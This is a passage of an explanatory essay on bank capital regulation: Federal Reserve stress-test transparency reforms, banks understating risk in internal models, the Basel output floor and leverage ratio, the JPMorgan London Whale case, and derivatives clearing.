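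Predictable results can be reasonable, since a bank's projected losses shouldn't change much if its loans hardly change from one year to the next. The danger is that banks learn which assets' risk the test understates and buy more of them, so that risk builds up where the test is least accurate.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Glasserman and Tangirala tested whether share prices did worse at banks with higher projected losses after one announcement, in March 2014, and found no significant link. Flannery's team tested whether prices moved at all, over nine dates. Investors may have cared more about projected revenue or capital than about loan losses, in which case both findings would hold. Hirtle, Kovner and Zeller later concluded that stress test results still gave markets new information, though all the researchers on this side of the argument had a connection to the Federal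 Reserve.

### Testing for falling rates while rates rose

The narrow range of scenarios was a problem in 2022 and 2023. In both years the severe scenario assumed a typical recession, in which investors buy government bonds and interest rates fall. Meanwhile, the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation by raising its policy rate, from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% by the middle of 2023.

The direction of interest rates matters because a bond loses value when they rise. Suppose a bank has paid 100 for a ten-year bond with an interest rate of 1.5%. If the market rate rises to 4%, as it did in 2022 and 2023, buyers will pay only about 80 for it. If the market rate falls to 0.5%, the bond is worth about 110. If the bank counts such changes in its capital, buying more long-dated bonds improves its result in a test that assumes falling rates.

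For this risk, the test projected gains instead of losses. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 after losing money on long-dated bonds, had not yet taken the test. But the banks that did take it learned nothing from the main scenario about the danger that was building up. Falling rates still helped banks in the 2026 test.

Secret models and wide discretion did not prevent this mistake. In 2022 the Federal Reserve's published guidelines for writing scenarios covered only unemployment and house prices in any detail, so it could have written a scenario with rising rates. It did examine other dangers in separate exercises, including a recession combined with inflation and the failure of large nonbank firms, as Barr (2025) recalled in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*. Those exercises did not directly affect capital requirements. Michael Barr was the Federal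 Reserve's vice chair for supervision for part of that time and is still on its board.

### The lawsuit and the new rules

Because the test was linked to capital requirements, the banks could argue that its models were binding rules. An American agency normally has to publish a draft of such a rule and consider the public's comments before adopting it. The Federal Reserve published a description of its models every year, with lists of the most important variables, but withheld the detail a bank would need to calculate its own result. In December 2024 it promised to publish the models and scenarios for comment, but bank trade groups still sued that month.

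Bowman, Barr's successor as vice chair for supervision, said the Federal Reserve had made its promise in order to avoid a lawsuit, and she regretted that it had not acted sooner. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Bowman, 2025), she complained that the old system told banks too little, that its results swung unreasonably from year to year, and that banks had no meaningful way to appeal.

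*Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025), a Federal Reserve staff memo to the board, sets out a plan to publish each model's equations, variables and coefficients, along with its known weaknesses and the alternatives that staff had considered. The Federal Reserve would also publish a draft scenario every October for at least 30 days of comment and settle the final version by the middle of February. To leave time for this, the test would start from banks' positions at the end of September instead of the end of December.

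The Federal Reserve would also have to invite comment on any "material" change to a model before using it. The memo proposed to call a change material if it would move any bank's projected CET1 ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average bank's by at least 0.1. These thresholds are low, given that the average bank's requirement can depend on a few tenths of a point. Almost any change that dealt seriously with a new risk would require public comment.

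The board approved the proposal by six votes to one in October 2025. It adopted the final rules by the same margin on 30 September 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Barr voted against both times. The final rules largely follow the proposal, according to the Brazilian news report *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* (TNOnline). They also require the Federal Reserve to test each bank with a large trading business against two market shocks every year and to count whichever causes the larger loss.

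From 2028 the Federal Reserve will average each bank's two latest results when it sets the stress capital buffer. It chose that date so that both results would come from models the public had commented on. It expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing the total. Averaging delays the response to real changes in a bank's risk. For example, a bank's projected fall in CET1 might rise from 3 to 5 percentage points because it has taken on riskier loans. Leaving dividends aside, its buffer would be 4% in the first year and would reach 5% only if the next test gave the same result.

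### The case for publishing the models

The strongest argument for publishing the models is that the test now imposes a costly legal requirement. A bank with a higher buffer has to hold more capital than its competitors, and under the old system it had to accept a number it could not reproduce. Waller (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, supported the change partly for this reason, arguing that publication would build confidence in the test's fairness. A bank that understands its requirement can also plan its lending better.

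Supporters of publication add that outsiders will find mistakes. The Federal Reserve's staff expect useful comments from academics and financial analysts as well as banks, and the groups that sued said that anyone would now be able to review the models (ABA Banking Journal (2025)). Morgan Stanley's successful request for a recalculation in 2025 shows that challenges can work, but the bank won its case before the models were public. The models do have other flaws, such as the revenue models' sensitivity to recent profits, which the Federal Reserve had already identified itself. Neither example shows that full publication was necessary.

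The complaint about yearly swings also has merit. Supervisors learn little about a bank's risk from accidents of timing, such as the unusual client positions that improved some banks' results in the 2025 test, and averaging results across years reduces their effect.

### Barr's objections

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, gave ten reasons for voting against the proposal. Several concern what banks will do once they know the Federal Reserve's models. A bank that can see which assets' risks the Federal Reserve underestimates can buy more of those assets. Since every large bank will see the same weak spots, they may all crowd into the same assets, which could make the financial system more fragile. Banks may also put less effort into their own risk models once they can run the Federal Reserve's. He called this a "model monoculture",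 and staff accept in their memo that it could happen.

His best example of gaming is the "macro hedge". In the late 2010s some banks bought cheap contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test, which reduced projected losses by billions of dollars at some of them. But the contracts were short-term, so a bank would have had to keep renewing them as a real recession approached, when they would have become prohibitively expensive. Banks did this without seeing the models, because they only needed to know the general shape of the scenario. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice, so the example shows both that banks will game the test and that examiners can catch them.

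Flannery and colleagues looked for another kind of gaming, in which banks change their mix of loans in response to test results, and found no significant change. This is weak evidence against gaming because their data covered only broad categories of loan, and a bank can swap safer company loans for riskier ones without changing the category's total. The data also come from years when banks could only guess at the models.

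Apart from gaming, Barr worries that the comments could be one-sided. Banks have every reason to object when a model overstates their losses, but none when it understates them. If the Federal Reserve responds to the comments, requirements may drift down even if every comment is correct. Comments on the 2026 scenario were more mixed than this suggests, since one commenter feared it would miss new risks. But banks can afford to examine thousands of pages of models every year, and few academics will.

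Barr also argued that the models had become more lenient before anyone had commented on them. He said the new models for credit, trading and operational losses would have left projected capital ratios about one percentage point higher in the 2024 or 2025 test, equivalent to roughly $115 billion of capital. The Federal Reserve's staff expected no material change in total requirements, because a new revenue model would offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, since the revenue model relies partly on banks' own estimates of income and expenses, which they would have an incentive to make rosier. The Federal Reserve asked for comments on improving its model of non-interest income in the same announcement that finalised the rules, according to 鲍's Chinese news report on the vote, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*.

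The process has already slowed the test down once, when the Federal Reserve left the 2026 results out of the buffers. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, said that this was the stagnation he had predicted, with requirements frozen at outdated levels. The one-year delay may only be a result of switching systems, but it would be more worrying if it recurred whenever the Federal Reserve wanted to make a large change.

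Barr instead wanted to stop using the test to set capital requirements. Under the plan in his September 2025 speech, most banks would have a fixed buffer of 2.5%, and the largest trading banks would face a higher requirement tied to their trading books. Because the test would no longer be a binding rule, the Federal Reserve could keep its models private, change them quickly and run as many scenarios as it liked. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, made a similar suggestion after the September vote.

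Under this approach, a fixed buffer would limit the harm when supervisors are wrong, while supervisors could use a stress test without legal consequences mainly to learn about the banks. Barr acknowledged that requirements would then fit each bank's risks less closely. A bank might also take the test less seriously if the result had no consequences for it.

### The precedent of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

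A published stress test has failed before, at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders and guarantee them for investors. In the years before the crisis, their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, used a stress test to set part of their capital requirement and published the model as a regulation. Both companies were still passing in 2008, the year the government had to take control of them. Barr cites their case as proof that a published test turns into a formula that misses growing risks.

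He relies on a 2015 study by Frame, Gerardi and Willen, *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, which traced the failure to two decisions by the regulator. The regulator left the model and its parameters unchanged for as long as the rule was in force, while mortgage lending changed. It also chose a path for house prices that was far too mild, so the test greatly underestimated mortgage losses.

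The case weakens the claim that publication gets errors corrected. The rule was public, but the model still went out of date. The two companies, which understood the model best, had no reason to complain that their requirement was too low. Barr expects the same one-sided pressure from banks.

It supports his other arguments less well. In Frame, Gerardi and Willen's explanation, a stale model and a mild scenario were enough, whether or not the companies gamed the test. The regulator did not update its model, which mattered more than publishing it. By contrast, the Federal Reserve has now committed to publishing its models every year and taking comments on each new scenario. Whether it can keep up is uncertain. Barr thought the yearly timetable unrealistic at current staffing levels, and tired staff with a fixed deadline may well prefer to leave last year's model alone.

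By law, the old stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to cover both large rises and large falls in interest rates, which the Federal Reserve's test did not do in 2022 and 2023. Congress included this requirement because rising rates had ruined savings banks in the 1980s, but the regulator then missed a collapse in house prices. The Federal Reserve, with that collapse in mind, missed the rise in rates. In both cases supervisors had prepared for the previous crisis, and it made no difference whether the models were public.

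### Can supervisors work out the risk, and can they foresee the failure?

Supervisors can now estimate much of a bank's risk without relying on the bank's own assessment, more so for loans than for complex derivatives. They could become less independent in estimating revenue if the Federal Reserve relies more on the industry's estimates. In their memo, the staff also proposed to collect some new data but stop collecting supporting documents, which average more than 10,000 pages per bank. The staff consider those documents unnecessary for the test and may be right, but examiners would have less to check the banks' figures against.

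Publication may also make banks' own models less useful as a check on the Federal Reserve's. If banks adopt the Federal Reserve's models, their estimates will match the official ones, and supervisors will lose the differences that can reveal a mistake by either side.

The test has been much worse at foreseeing how a bank would fail. It can reveal only the weaknesses its scenario strains, and in 2022 and 2023 the scenario strained the wrong ones. The second market shock should help, because interest rates can rise in one shock and fall in the other. But it applies only to banks with large trading businesses and is aimed at their trading books. The test still applies only one main scenario to the bonds that banks hold as long-term investments, and the 2026 scenario again assumed falling interest rates.

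## Banks' own risk models and the output floor

Banks cannot use their own models to reduce their risk-weighted assets (RWA) in the Federal Reserve's stress test, but they have more room to do so under ordinary capital requirements. With its supervisor's approval, a large bank may set the risk weights on its loans with an internal model, and many big banks outside the United States do so. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) found that credit risk, the risk that borrowers do not repay, accounted for about two-thirds of the capital requirements of 102 large banks.

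### How an estimate becomes a risk weight

The bank starts by estimating the chance that a borrower will default within the next year. If the borrower is a company, the bank relies mostly on its accounts but also considers things like the quality of its managers. A loan officer can override an estimate that looks unreasonable. In the simpler version, this is the only number the bank estimates. In the advanced version, it also estimates how much the borrower would owe at the time of default and how much the bank would lose.

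A formula in the Basel rules turns the chance of default, PD, into a capital requirement. The first step gives the share of similar borrowers that would default in a year so bad that it comes about once in a thousand:

share defaulting = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)]

N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. R measures how strongly borrowers tend to default together, and the rules set it at about 0.19 for a company with a PD of 1%. For that company the formula gives 14%, which means that 14 in 100 such borrowers would default in the terrible year, compared with one in 100 in an ordinary year.

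The rest is arithmetic. In the simpler version, the rules assumed under Basel II that the bank loses 45% of what a defaulting company owes. They subtract the loss expected in an ordinary year, which the bank's provisions should already cover, and scale the result up by 1.26 because a loan lasting two and a half years can deteriorate without defaulting:

(14.0% × 45% − 1% × 45%) × 1.26 = 7.4%

The bank needs 7.4 of capital for every 100 it lends. Since the requirement is 8% of risk-weighted assets, the loan's risk weight is 92%. The table repeats this calculation for other estimates, without the general 6% uplift that Basel II added at the end.

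| Bank's estimate of the chance of default | Risk weight | Capital needed per 100 lent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 20% | 1.6 |
| 0.1% | 30% | 2.4 |
| 0.5% | 70% | 5.6 |
| 1% | 92% | 7.4 |
| 5% | 150% | 12.0 |
| 10% | 193% | 15.4 |

A bank that lowers its estimate of a borrower's probability of default from 1% to 0.5% cuts its capital requirement by a quarter. With 74 of capital, it could lend 1,000 on the first estimate and about 1,330 on the second, to the same kind of borrower. The formula is steepest when the estimate is low. Lowering an estimate of 0.1% by 0.05 percentage points reduces the risk weight by ten points, while the same change to an estimate of 10% reduces it by less than half a point.

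Default estimates are also hardest to check for safe borrowers. A bank with 200 loans, each with a 0.1% annual probability of default, should average one default every five years. If it sees none in five years, it can't tell whether the true probability was 0.1% or 0.05%, yet the higher figure requires about 50% more capital. Banks gain most from a low estimate on these loans, where evidence against it takes longest to arrive.

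### One list of borrowers, 32 banks

In 2012 the Basel Committee tested how much banks' models disagree by giving 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions the same list of borrowers: 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 large companies. Each bank reported its estimated probability of default for every borrower to which it had an exposure. Banks using the advanced approach also reported how much they expected to lose if the borrower defaulted. Because the banks were rating the same borrowers, real differences in risk could not explain much of the variation in their estimates.

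The banks usually agreed on which of two borrowers was riskier, but they disagreed about how risky each one was, and most of all about how much they would lose if it defaulted. For many of the governments on the list, the middle half of the banks' loss estimates covered a range 25 to 35 percentage points wide. Defaults by governments and large firms are so rare that banks had little data of their own and relied on judgment where data was missing. Examiners found that some of the banks with unusual results had applied estimates drawn from medium-sized companies to very large ones.

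The Committee then calculated how a 10% capital ratio would change if each bank replaced its own risk weights with the median ones. For 22 of the 32 banks, the ratio would move by less than one percentage point. For the most extreme banks, it would move by as much as two points, up or down, so two banks that both report 10% might have very different levels of protection against losses.

These results are less alarming than they first look. The Committee attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in credit risk weights across a wider group of banks to real differences in what the banks held, which Basel II was meant to capture. The exercise also covered less than a tenth of the participating banks' lending to companies, and only the largest, safest kind. But the Committee could measure only how much banks disagreed, because the true risk is unknown, and two banks that agree may both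 be wrong. A scatter of high and low estimates also does not show that banks bias their estimates downwards. Testing for that requires comparing estimates with actual defaults, or comparing a bank that gains from a low estimate with one that does not.

### Estimates that counted and estimates that did not

Germany's adoption of Basel II in 2007 happened to make that comparison possible. Supervisors had to approve each bank's models one loan portfolio at a time, which took years. In the meantime, a bank's capital requirement depended on its own default estimates for some loans and still used a fixed weight for others, but the bank reported estimates for both.

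*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the German central bank's register of large loans. Of 1,603 banks, the 45 largest and most sophisticated applied to use models, and they made about half the loans in the sample. The paper compares two of these banks' estimates of the chance that the same company would default within a year, when one bank's estimate already set its capital and the other's did not yet. The estimates that already set capital were 22% to 29% lower.

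| Loans at the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimate sets the capital requirement | Estimate does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual yearly default rates | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

For loans where the banks' estimates of default rates did not affect capital requirements, the estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. Where they did affect capital requirements, they were too low in every year, through both the recession and the recovery. Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%, if they had used actual default rates. That figure is rough and probably overstates the shortfall, because the capital formula is meant to use a long-run average and the period included a deep recession. The comparison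 between the two groups of loans is more reliable because both went through the same recession.

The banks charged higher interest rates on the loans they rated as safer in their models, which suggests that someone in the bank knew the risk was higher.

The order in which supervisors approved portfolios cannot easily explain the bias. They approved the models that were better at separating companies that would default from those that would not first, which should have made the approved estimates more accurate. The understatement was also largest where banks gained most from it: among the safest borrowers, at banks with the least capital to spare, and under the advanced approach, which gives banks the most discretion.

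This does not prove that anyone falsified the estimates. When a portfolio moved to the new regime, the estimates for existing customers did not drop, and the gap appeared only in new lending. Banks underestimated defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made the year before. The economists compare this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people have a stake in it. A bank whose model underestimates the risk of some kinds of borrower will find those loans cheap to hold and make more of them, even if nobody manipulates the model, so supervisors looking for fraud would have found none.

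American evidence supports the same conclusion. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), by Matthew Plosser and João Santos of the New York Fed, examines syndicated loans, which several banks make together to one company. It compares the risk estimates that the banks in each syndicate filed for the same borrower. Banks with less capital gave systematically lower estimates than their partners, and the differences were larger for big, risky and opaque loans. Their estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates they charged. Poor modelling alone would produce errors in both directions, and it would be a coincidence if the low estimates were concentrated at the banks that most needed to reduce their capital requirements.

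### JPMorgan halves a risk figure

A trading-book case at JPMorgan shows how such a model change looks to a bank and to its supervisor. The bank's Chief Investment Office invested its spare deposits. A small team in the office's London branch also traded credit derivatives, and one of its traders took positions so large that rivals called him the London Whale. This account comes mainly from *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a 2013 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

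In January 2012 the office exceeded its limit for value-at-risk, which JPMorgan measured here as the loss that trading should exceed on only one day in twenty. The office responded by bringing in a new value-at-risk model that its own staff had developed. The bank approved the model at the end of the month, and the office's figure fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, ending the breach. Over the first quarter of 2012, the net size of the credit portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion.

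By the end of 2012 the trades had lost at least $6.2 billion. JPMorgan's own inquiry found in January 2013 that staff had run the new model through spreadsheets, copying and pasting figures by hand, and that one formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average. The mistake probably made markets look about half as volatile as they were. In May 2012 the bank had gone back to the old model and restated the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

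Another of the bank's models, which measured the loss that could occur over a whole year, had come much closer. It had produced a figure of $6.3 billion by early March, but a risk manager in the Chief Investment Office had dismissed the results as garbage, and people in the bank believed the other model's more convenient figure.

The OCC, which had dozens of examiners at JPMorgan, received reports of the limit breaches and notice that a new model would soon sharply lower the risk figure. The subcommittee found that the agency did not question the change. The OCC's ignorance was therefore partly a choice, because examiners needed no mathematics to see that it was odd for the risk figure to halve while the portfolio was growing.

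JPMorgan survived easily, with a record profit of more than $21 billion that year, so the affair is little evidence of whether bad models can bring down a large bank. It is some evidence of how long a wrong model can stay in use when it makes the people who built it look good.

### Correcting the models: the European review

When the European Central Bank became the supervisor of the euro area's largest banks in 2014, it inherited hundreds of internal models that national authorities had approved under different standards. Between 2016 and 2021, as part of its Targeted Review of Internal Models (TRIM), it sent teams into 65 banks for 200 investigations of models for loans, trading and derivatives counterparties. The teams examined each model's data, calibration and compliance with the rules.

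The ECB found more than 5,000 shortcomings in banks' internal models, many of them serious. It ordered banks to repair the models and, until they did, to add safety margins or accept limits on the models' use. Those corrections raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% of the amounts under review. The ECB still concluded in 2021 that banks could keep using internal models once they had dealt with the findings.

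This is by far the largest direct attempt any supervisor has made to close the knowledge gap on internal models. The direction of the corrections fits the German evidence. If banks' errors had been innocent, fixing them should have raised some requirements and lowered others, with a smaller net effect. This inference is not conclusive, because supervisors look for understatement and add a margin when they are unsure. Still, 12% is a large correction to models that supervisors had already approved.

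Inspecting the models took five years and a large staff, and banks change their models all the time. Behn and colleagues note that many banks run more than a hundred risk models with thousands of parameters in total. Approved German models already had to pass a check every year, and their estimates were still too low. An inspection can also show that a bank followed a sound procedure without showing that its estimates are right. Where defaults are rare, inspectors have no more data than the bank does.

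### The output floor

In the final part of Basel III, agreed in 2017, the Basel Committee responded by limiting how much banks can lower their capital requirements by using their own models. Under the output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets (RWA) cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give for the same assets, using common risk weights set by regulators.

Take two banks that each have standardised RWA of 1,000. The floor for both is 725.

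| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| RWA from its own models | 500 | 800 |
| RWA that counts | 725 | 800 |
| Capital at 8% before the floor | 40 | 64 |
| Capital at 8% with the floor | 58 | 64 |

Bank A has to find another 18 of capital, and it no longer has a reason to push its estimates down, since nothing below 725 counts. The floor does not affect Bank B, however wrong its model is. If Bank B's loans are as risky as the standardised weights imply, it needs 80 of capital but has 64, and the rule does not reveal the shortfall. Bank A's low figure may be correct if it lends only to excellent borrowers, in which case the extra 18 covers a risk that does not exist. The supervisor can apply the floor without knowing how risky either bank's loans are, and learns nothing about that from the calculation.

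In the German data, loans with model-based requirements had an average risk weight of 49.0%. Loans at the same banks still under the fixed weights, with about as much collateral, averaged 61.6%, so a 72.5% floor would have been 44.7%. On these averages, a floor on that portfolio alone would not have raised the model-based figure, even though the estimates behind it were far too low. The comparison is loose because the two groups contain different loans. In practice, the floor applies to the whole bank, which makes it stricter for banks with a lot of mortgages, because modelled weights for mortgages are often very low. It also lets a bank offset a very low figure for mortgages with a higher one for company loans and stay above the floor.

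The 2017 agreement therefore also limited the inputs to banks' models. It set a minimum default estimate of 0.05% for loans to companies, and it stopped banks from estimating their own loss rates on loans to big companies and other banks, where the 32 banks' estimates had diverged because they had too little data. The Basel Committee had listed such limits among its options after the 2013 exercise.

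The floor is also only as accurate as the standardised weights it is based on. If regulators set an asset's weight too low, 72.5% of that weight is too low as well, and every bank has the same reason to buy the asset. Before 2008, low fixed weights on highly rated mortgage securities helped make them popular with banks. Banks' own models at least go wrong in different ways. The Basel Committee made this point in 2013, when it warned against full harmonisation because banks that measure risk in the same way may all sell at once. Michael Barr raised a similar concern, that banks would copy the Federal Reserve's published models.

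### The dog, the frisbee and the leverage ratio

Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, thought bank regulation had become too complicated. In *The dog and the frisbee*, a 2012 speech written with his colleague Vasileios Madouros, he pointed out that calculating a frisbee's flight takes advanced physics, yet a dog can catch one by running so that the angle at which it sees the frisbee stays roughly constant. Haldane argued that this simple rule works because it ignores most of the information. When the world is uncertain and the historical record is short and misleading, he said, a model with many parameters fits the quirks of its data and then fails on new cases, while a crude rule has fewer parameters to get wrong.

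"The Dog and the Frisbee" (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) argues that bank capital rules became more complex when they should have become simpler. Basel I was 30 pages long, Basel II was 347 and Basel III was already 616. The paper examines the capital of about 100 large banks at the end of 2006. The simple ratio of capital to total assets was clearly higher at the banks that survived than at those that failed, but the risk-weighted ratio did not reliably distinguish the two groups.

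Basel III includes such a ratio, the backstop without risk weights that the FSA had wanted in 2009. A bank's core capital must be at least 3% of its total assets plus some off-balance-sheet commitments. If Bank A, with modelled RWA of 500, has total assets of 1,500, it needs at least 45 of capital whatever its models produce, compared with 40 on its models alone (setting aside small differences in which capital counts).

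Haldane's evidence deserves somewhat less weight because it comes from a single crisis and because most of those banks faced no leverage requirement in 2006. They had no reason to manage their leverage ratios, but strong reason to manage their risk-weighted ones. The leverage ratio might therefore have looked more reliable than it would once banks had to meet a requirement.

The main argument for risk-sensitive rules is that banks take more risk when the rules ignore it. Under Basel I, every company loan needed the same capital, so a bank earned more on its capital by lending to riskier companies. This complaint led to Basel II. A leverage ratio creates the same incentive on a larger scale. *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang, ECB working paper, 2017) found that European banks close to the leverage limit took somewhat more risk, but the extra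 capital they had to hold more than made up for it, so they became safer.

In November 2025 American regulators lowered the leverage requirement for the largest banking groups from a flat 5% to 3% plus half of each group's surcharge for global importance. They argued that the old requirement had become the main constraint rather than a backstop, which discouraged banks from holding and trading Treasury bonds.

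Banks' models seem to show which loans are riskier but to be unreliable about how much capital is needed in total. The 32 banks in the Basel exercise ranked borrowers consistently, and the German models distinguished weak companies from strong ones well but understated the chance of default for both. A rule that used banks' estimates to rank loans by risk and let regulators set the overall level of capital would draw on the models' strength. Behn and colleagues are closer to Haldane's view and conclude that simpler, more transparent rules with less discretion for banks could work better.

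### Where the American rules stand

In the United States the floor has been higher than 72.5% for years. Senator Susan Collins's amendment to the Dodd-Frank Act prevents banks from using internal models to go below the generally applicable requirement. The largest banks calculate their ratios with both the standardised approach and their own models, and the stricter result binds, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*. A bank's loan model can therefore raise its requirement but never lower it below the standardised figure.

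Regulators have since tried twice to finish Basel III. The July 2023 proposal, which Barr led, would have ended the use of banks' own models for credit risk and operational risk (losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed systems). It would also have applied the new standardised weights to every bank with at least $100 billion of assets. The proposal would have raised the affected groups' CET1 requirements by an estimated 16%, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Banks lobbied hard against it. A revised plan in 2024 would have reduced the increase to 9% for the largest banks, but regulators did not adopt it either.

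The proposal of 19 March 2026 withdraws the 2023 one but keeps its treatment of models. Banks could no longer use their own models for credit and operational risk, and the largest banks would make a single calculation with weights set by regulators. In practice this covers the largest global banks and others with at least about $700 billion of assets. The Federal Reserve's board voted six to one to publish the proposal and two companion rules, with Barr against. The staff estimated that the package would lower CET1 requirements by 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for the next tier and 7.8% for smaller ones, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026).

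Dropping the models does not cause the fall in capital requirements at the largest banks. *The Newly Proposed Rules on Banks' Capital Requirements* (Getlen, 2026) cites an industry group's breakdown in which the Basel proposal raises these banks' requirements by 1.4% and a lighter surcharge for global importance cuts them by 3.8%. The net cut of 2.4% is half the staff's figure, presumably because the staff counted more changes, but both estimates show a cut. Both American proposals took the power to set risk weights on loans away from the banks, and the long dispute has mostly been over how high the weights and surcharges should be.

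Smaller banks may opt into the new approach, and the agencies expect up to a third of them to cut their requirements significantly by doing so, according to Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution*. A bank will naturally calculate both requirements and choose the lower, which is a mild form of the freedom that internal models gave. The rules would be stricter in one respect for the tier of banks just below the largest, which would have to count unrealised gains and losses on certain bonds in their capital, with a five-year transition.

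The March proposal moves away from banks' own models except in trading, where banks can keep using them for market risk if supervisors approve each desk. It also leaves out the output floor that the 2023 version would have applied. Desk-by-desk approval is a more demanding test than JPMorgan's old model faced. Under the Basel standard for trading, a desk loses its model if its losses exceed the 99% value-at-risk more than 12 times in a year, when an accurate model would produce two or three such days. That check works only after losses have started. The floor is a cruder protection, but it would have limited the benefit of a bad model from the first day, including in the part of the bank where the London case happened.

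The rules are not yet law. On 1 December 2026, Michelle Bowman told Congress that she expected the Federal Reserve to vote on them before the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*). The next day, *Lazít a Fed* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reported that bankers no longer expected large changes to the text, though they still wanted some. One dispute concerns credit lines that a bank can cancel at any time, such as unused credit card limits. Banks now need no capital against these lines, and the proposal would treat 10% of the unused amount as if the customer had borrowed it. Banks warn that they would offer less credit, while regulators doubt that banks would cancel the lines in a crisis.

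The campaign group Better Markets has also sued, accusing Bowman of secretly meeting the heads of Wall Street banks to shape the rules. In November, the Federal Reserve and Bowman asked the court to dismiss the case as premature because the rules are still pending (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*).

### The European Union and Britain

The EU and Britain kept banks' own risk models and adopted the output floor. The EU's floor took effect in January 2025, and Britain's is due to start in January 2027. Both rise in steps and reach the full level in the same year.

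| From 1 January | EU floor | UK floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50% | – |
| 2026 | 55% | – |
| 2027 | 60% | 60% |
| 2028 | 65% | 65% |
| 2029 | 70% | 70% |
| 2030 | 72.5% | 72.5% |

The EU and Britain have both been slower with the new rules for trading. The EU postponed them to 2026 and then to January 2027, partly because it did not want its banks to face them before American banks did. Britain plans to bring in most of its trading rules in 2027 and the part on internal models a year later.

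The EU also softened the floor. Most European companies have no credit rating, and the standardised approach gives unrated companies a risk weight of 100%. Until the end of 2032, a bank may use 65% when calculating the floor if its own model puts the company's chance of default at 0.5% or less. In the German study, banks understated risk most for this kind of borrower. The floor is meant to limit the effect of banks' own estimates, but for these loans it still partly depends on them.

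## Central clearing and reporting of derivatives

In August 2008 Patrick Parkinson of the Federal Reserve needed to know which firms held derivatives with Lehman and on what terms, and he could not find out. Risk weights and stress tests would have helped little, because they measure what one bank can lose, and the danger in derivatives lay in the links between firms. In September 2009 the leaders of the G20 group of large economies agreed that standardised derivatives would go through central counterparties, or clearing houses, by the end of 2012, and that firms would report their private derivative trades to databases called trade repositories. The Dodd-Frank Act and a 2012 EU regulation put both commitments into law.

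### A private contract between two banks

Suppose Bank A agrees to pay Bank B a fixed 3% a year on $100 million for five years, and B agrees to pay A whatever the short-term market rate turns out to be. This is an interest rate swap, the most common kind of derivative. Neither bank pays the other the $100 million, called the notional amount, which is only used to calculate the size of the payments.

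The swap is worth nothing to either side at the start. If five-year rates then jump to 4%, A is paying a percentage point less than the market rate, and the contract is worth about $4.5 million to A. If B then fails, A has to pay somebody else about $4.5 million to get the same terms. This possible loss is called counterparty risk.

The notional amount is therefore a poor guide to what firms could lose. At the end of 2025, private derivatives worldwide had a notional amount of $844.6 trillion, according to *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026), an analysis of Bank for International Settlements data by ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association. The contracts' market value was $22.8 trillion. Once each pair of firms had set off what they owed each other, $3.4 trillion was left, and collateral covered much of that.

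Before the reforms, the two parties to a private derivatives contract decided whether either had to post collateral. Under AIG's contracts, much of the collateral was not due until its credit rating fell.

### How a clearing house takes over

With central clearing, A and B still agree the swap between themselves but then send it to a clearing house, which replaces their contract with two new ones on the same terms, taking B's side against A and A's side against B. The clearing house owes one bank exactly what the other owes it, so it loses nothing when interest rates change, as long as both pay. Only members, mostly large banks, deal with the clearing house directly. A pension fund or hedge fund clears through a member, which guarantees its trades.

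The clearing house then collects two kinds of margin. Every day it revalues the contracts, takes cash from the side that has lost money and passes it to the side that has gained. This is variation margin, and it stops debts from piling up. In the example, B would have paid the $4.5 million as soon as rates moved.

Initial margin is a deposit that both sides make at the start. If B stops paying, the clearing house has to find someone to take over B's contracts, and prices may move against it in the meantime. The deposit should cover that movement, usually over about five days for swaps, in at least 99% of cases. The clearing house estimates the movement with a statistical model of past prices, closely related to the value-at-risk models that banks used for their trading books.

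Members also pay into a shared default fund, for losses larger than the deposits. International standards require the most important clearing houses to hold enough to survive the failure of the two members that would cost them most. The rules fix the order in which everyone pays. Suppose B fails and replacing its contracts costs 50:

| Who pays, in order | Available | Used |
|---|---|---|
| B's initial margin | 30 | 30 |
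| B's share of the default fund | 5 | 5 |
| The clearing house's own capital | 2 | 2 |
| The other members' shares of the default fund | 100 | 13 |

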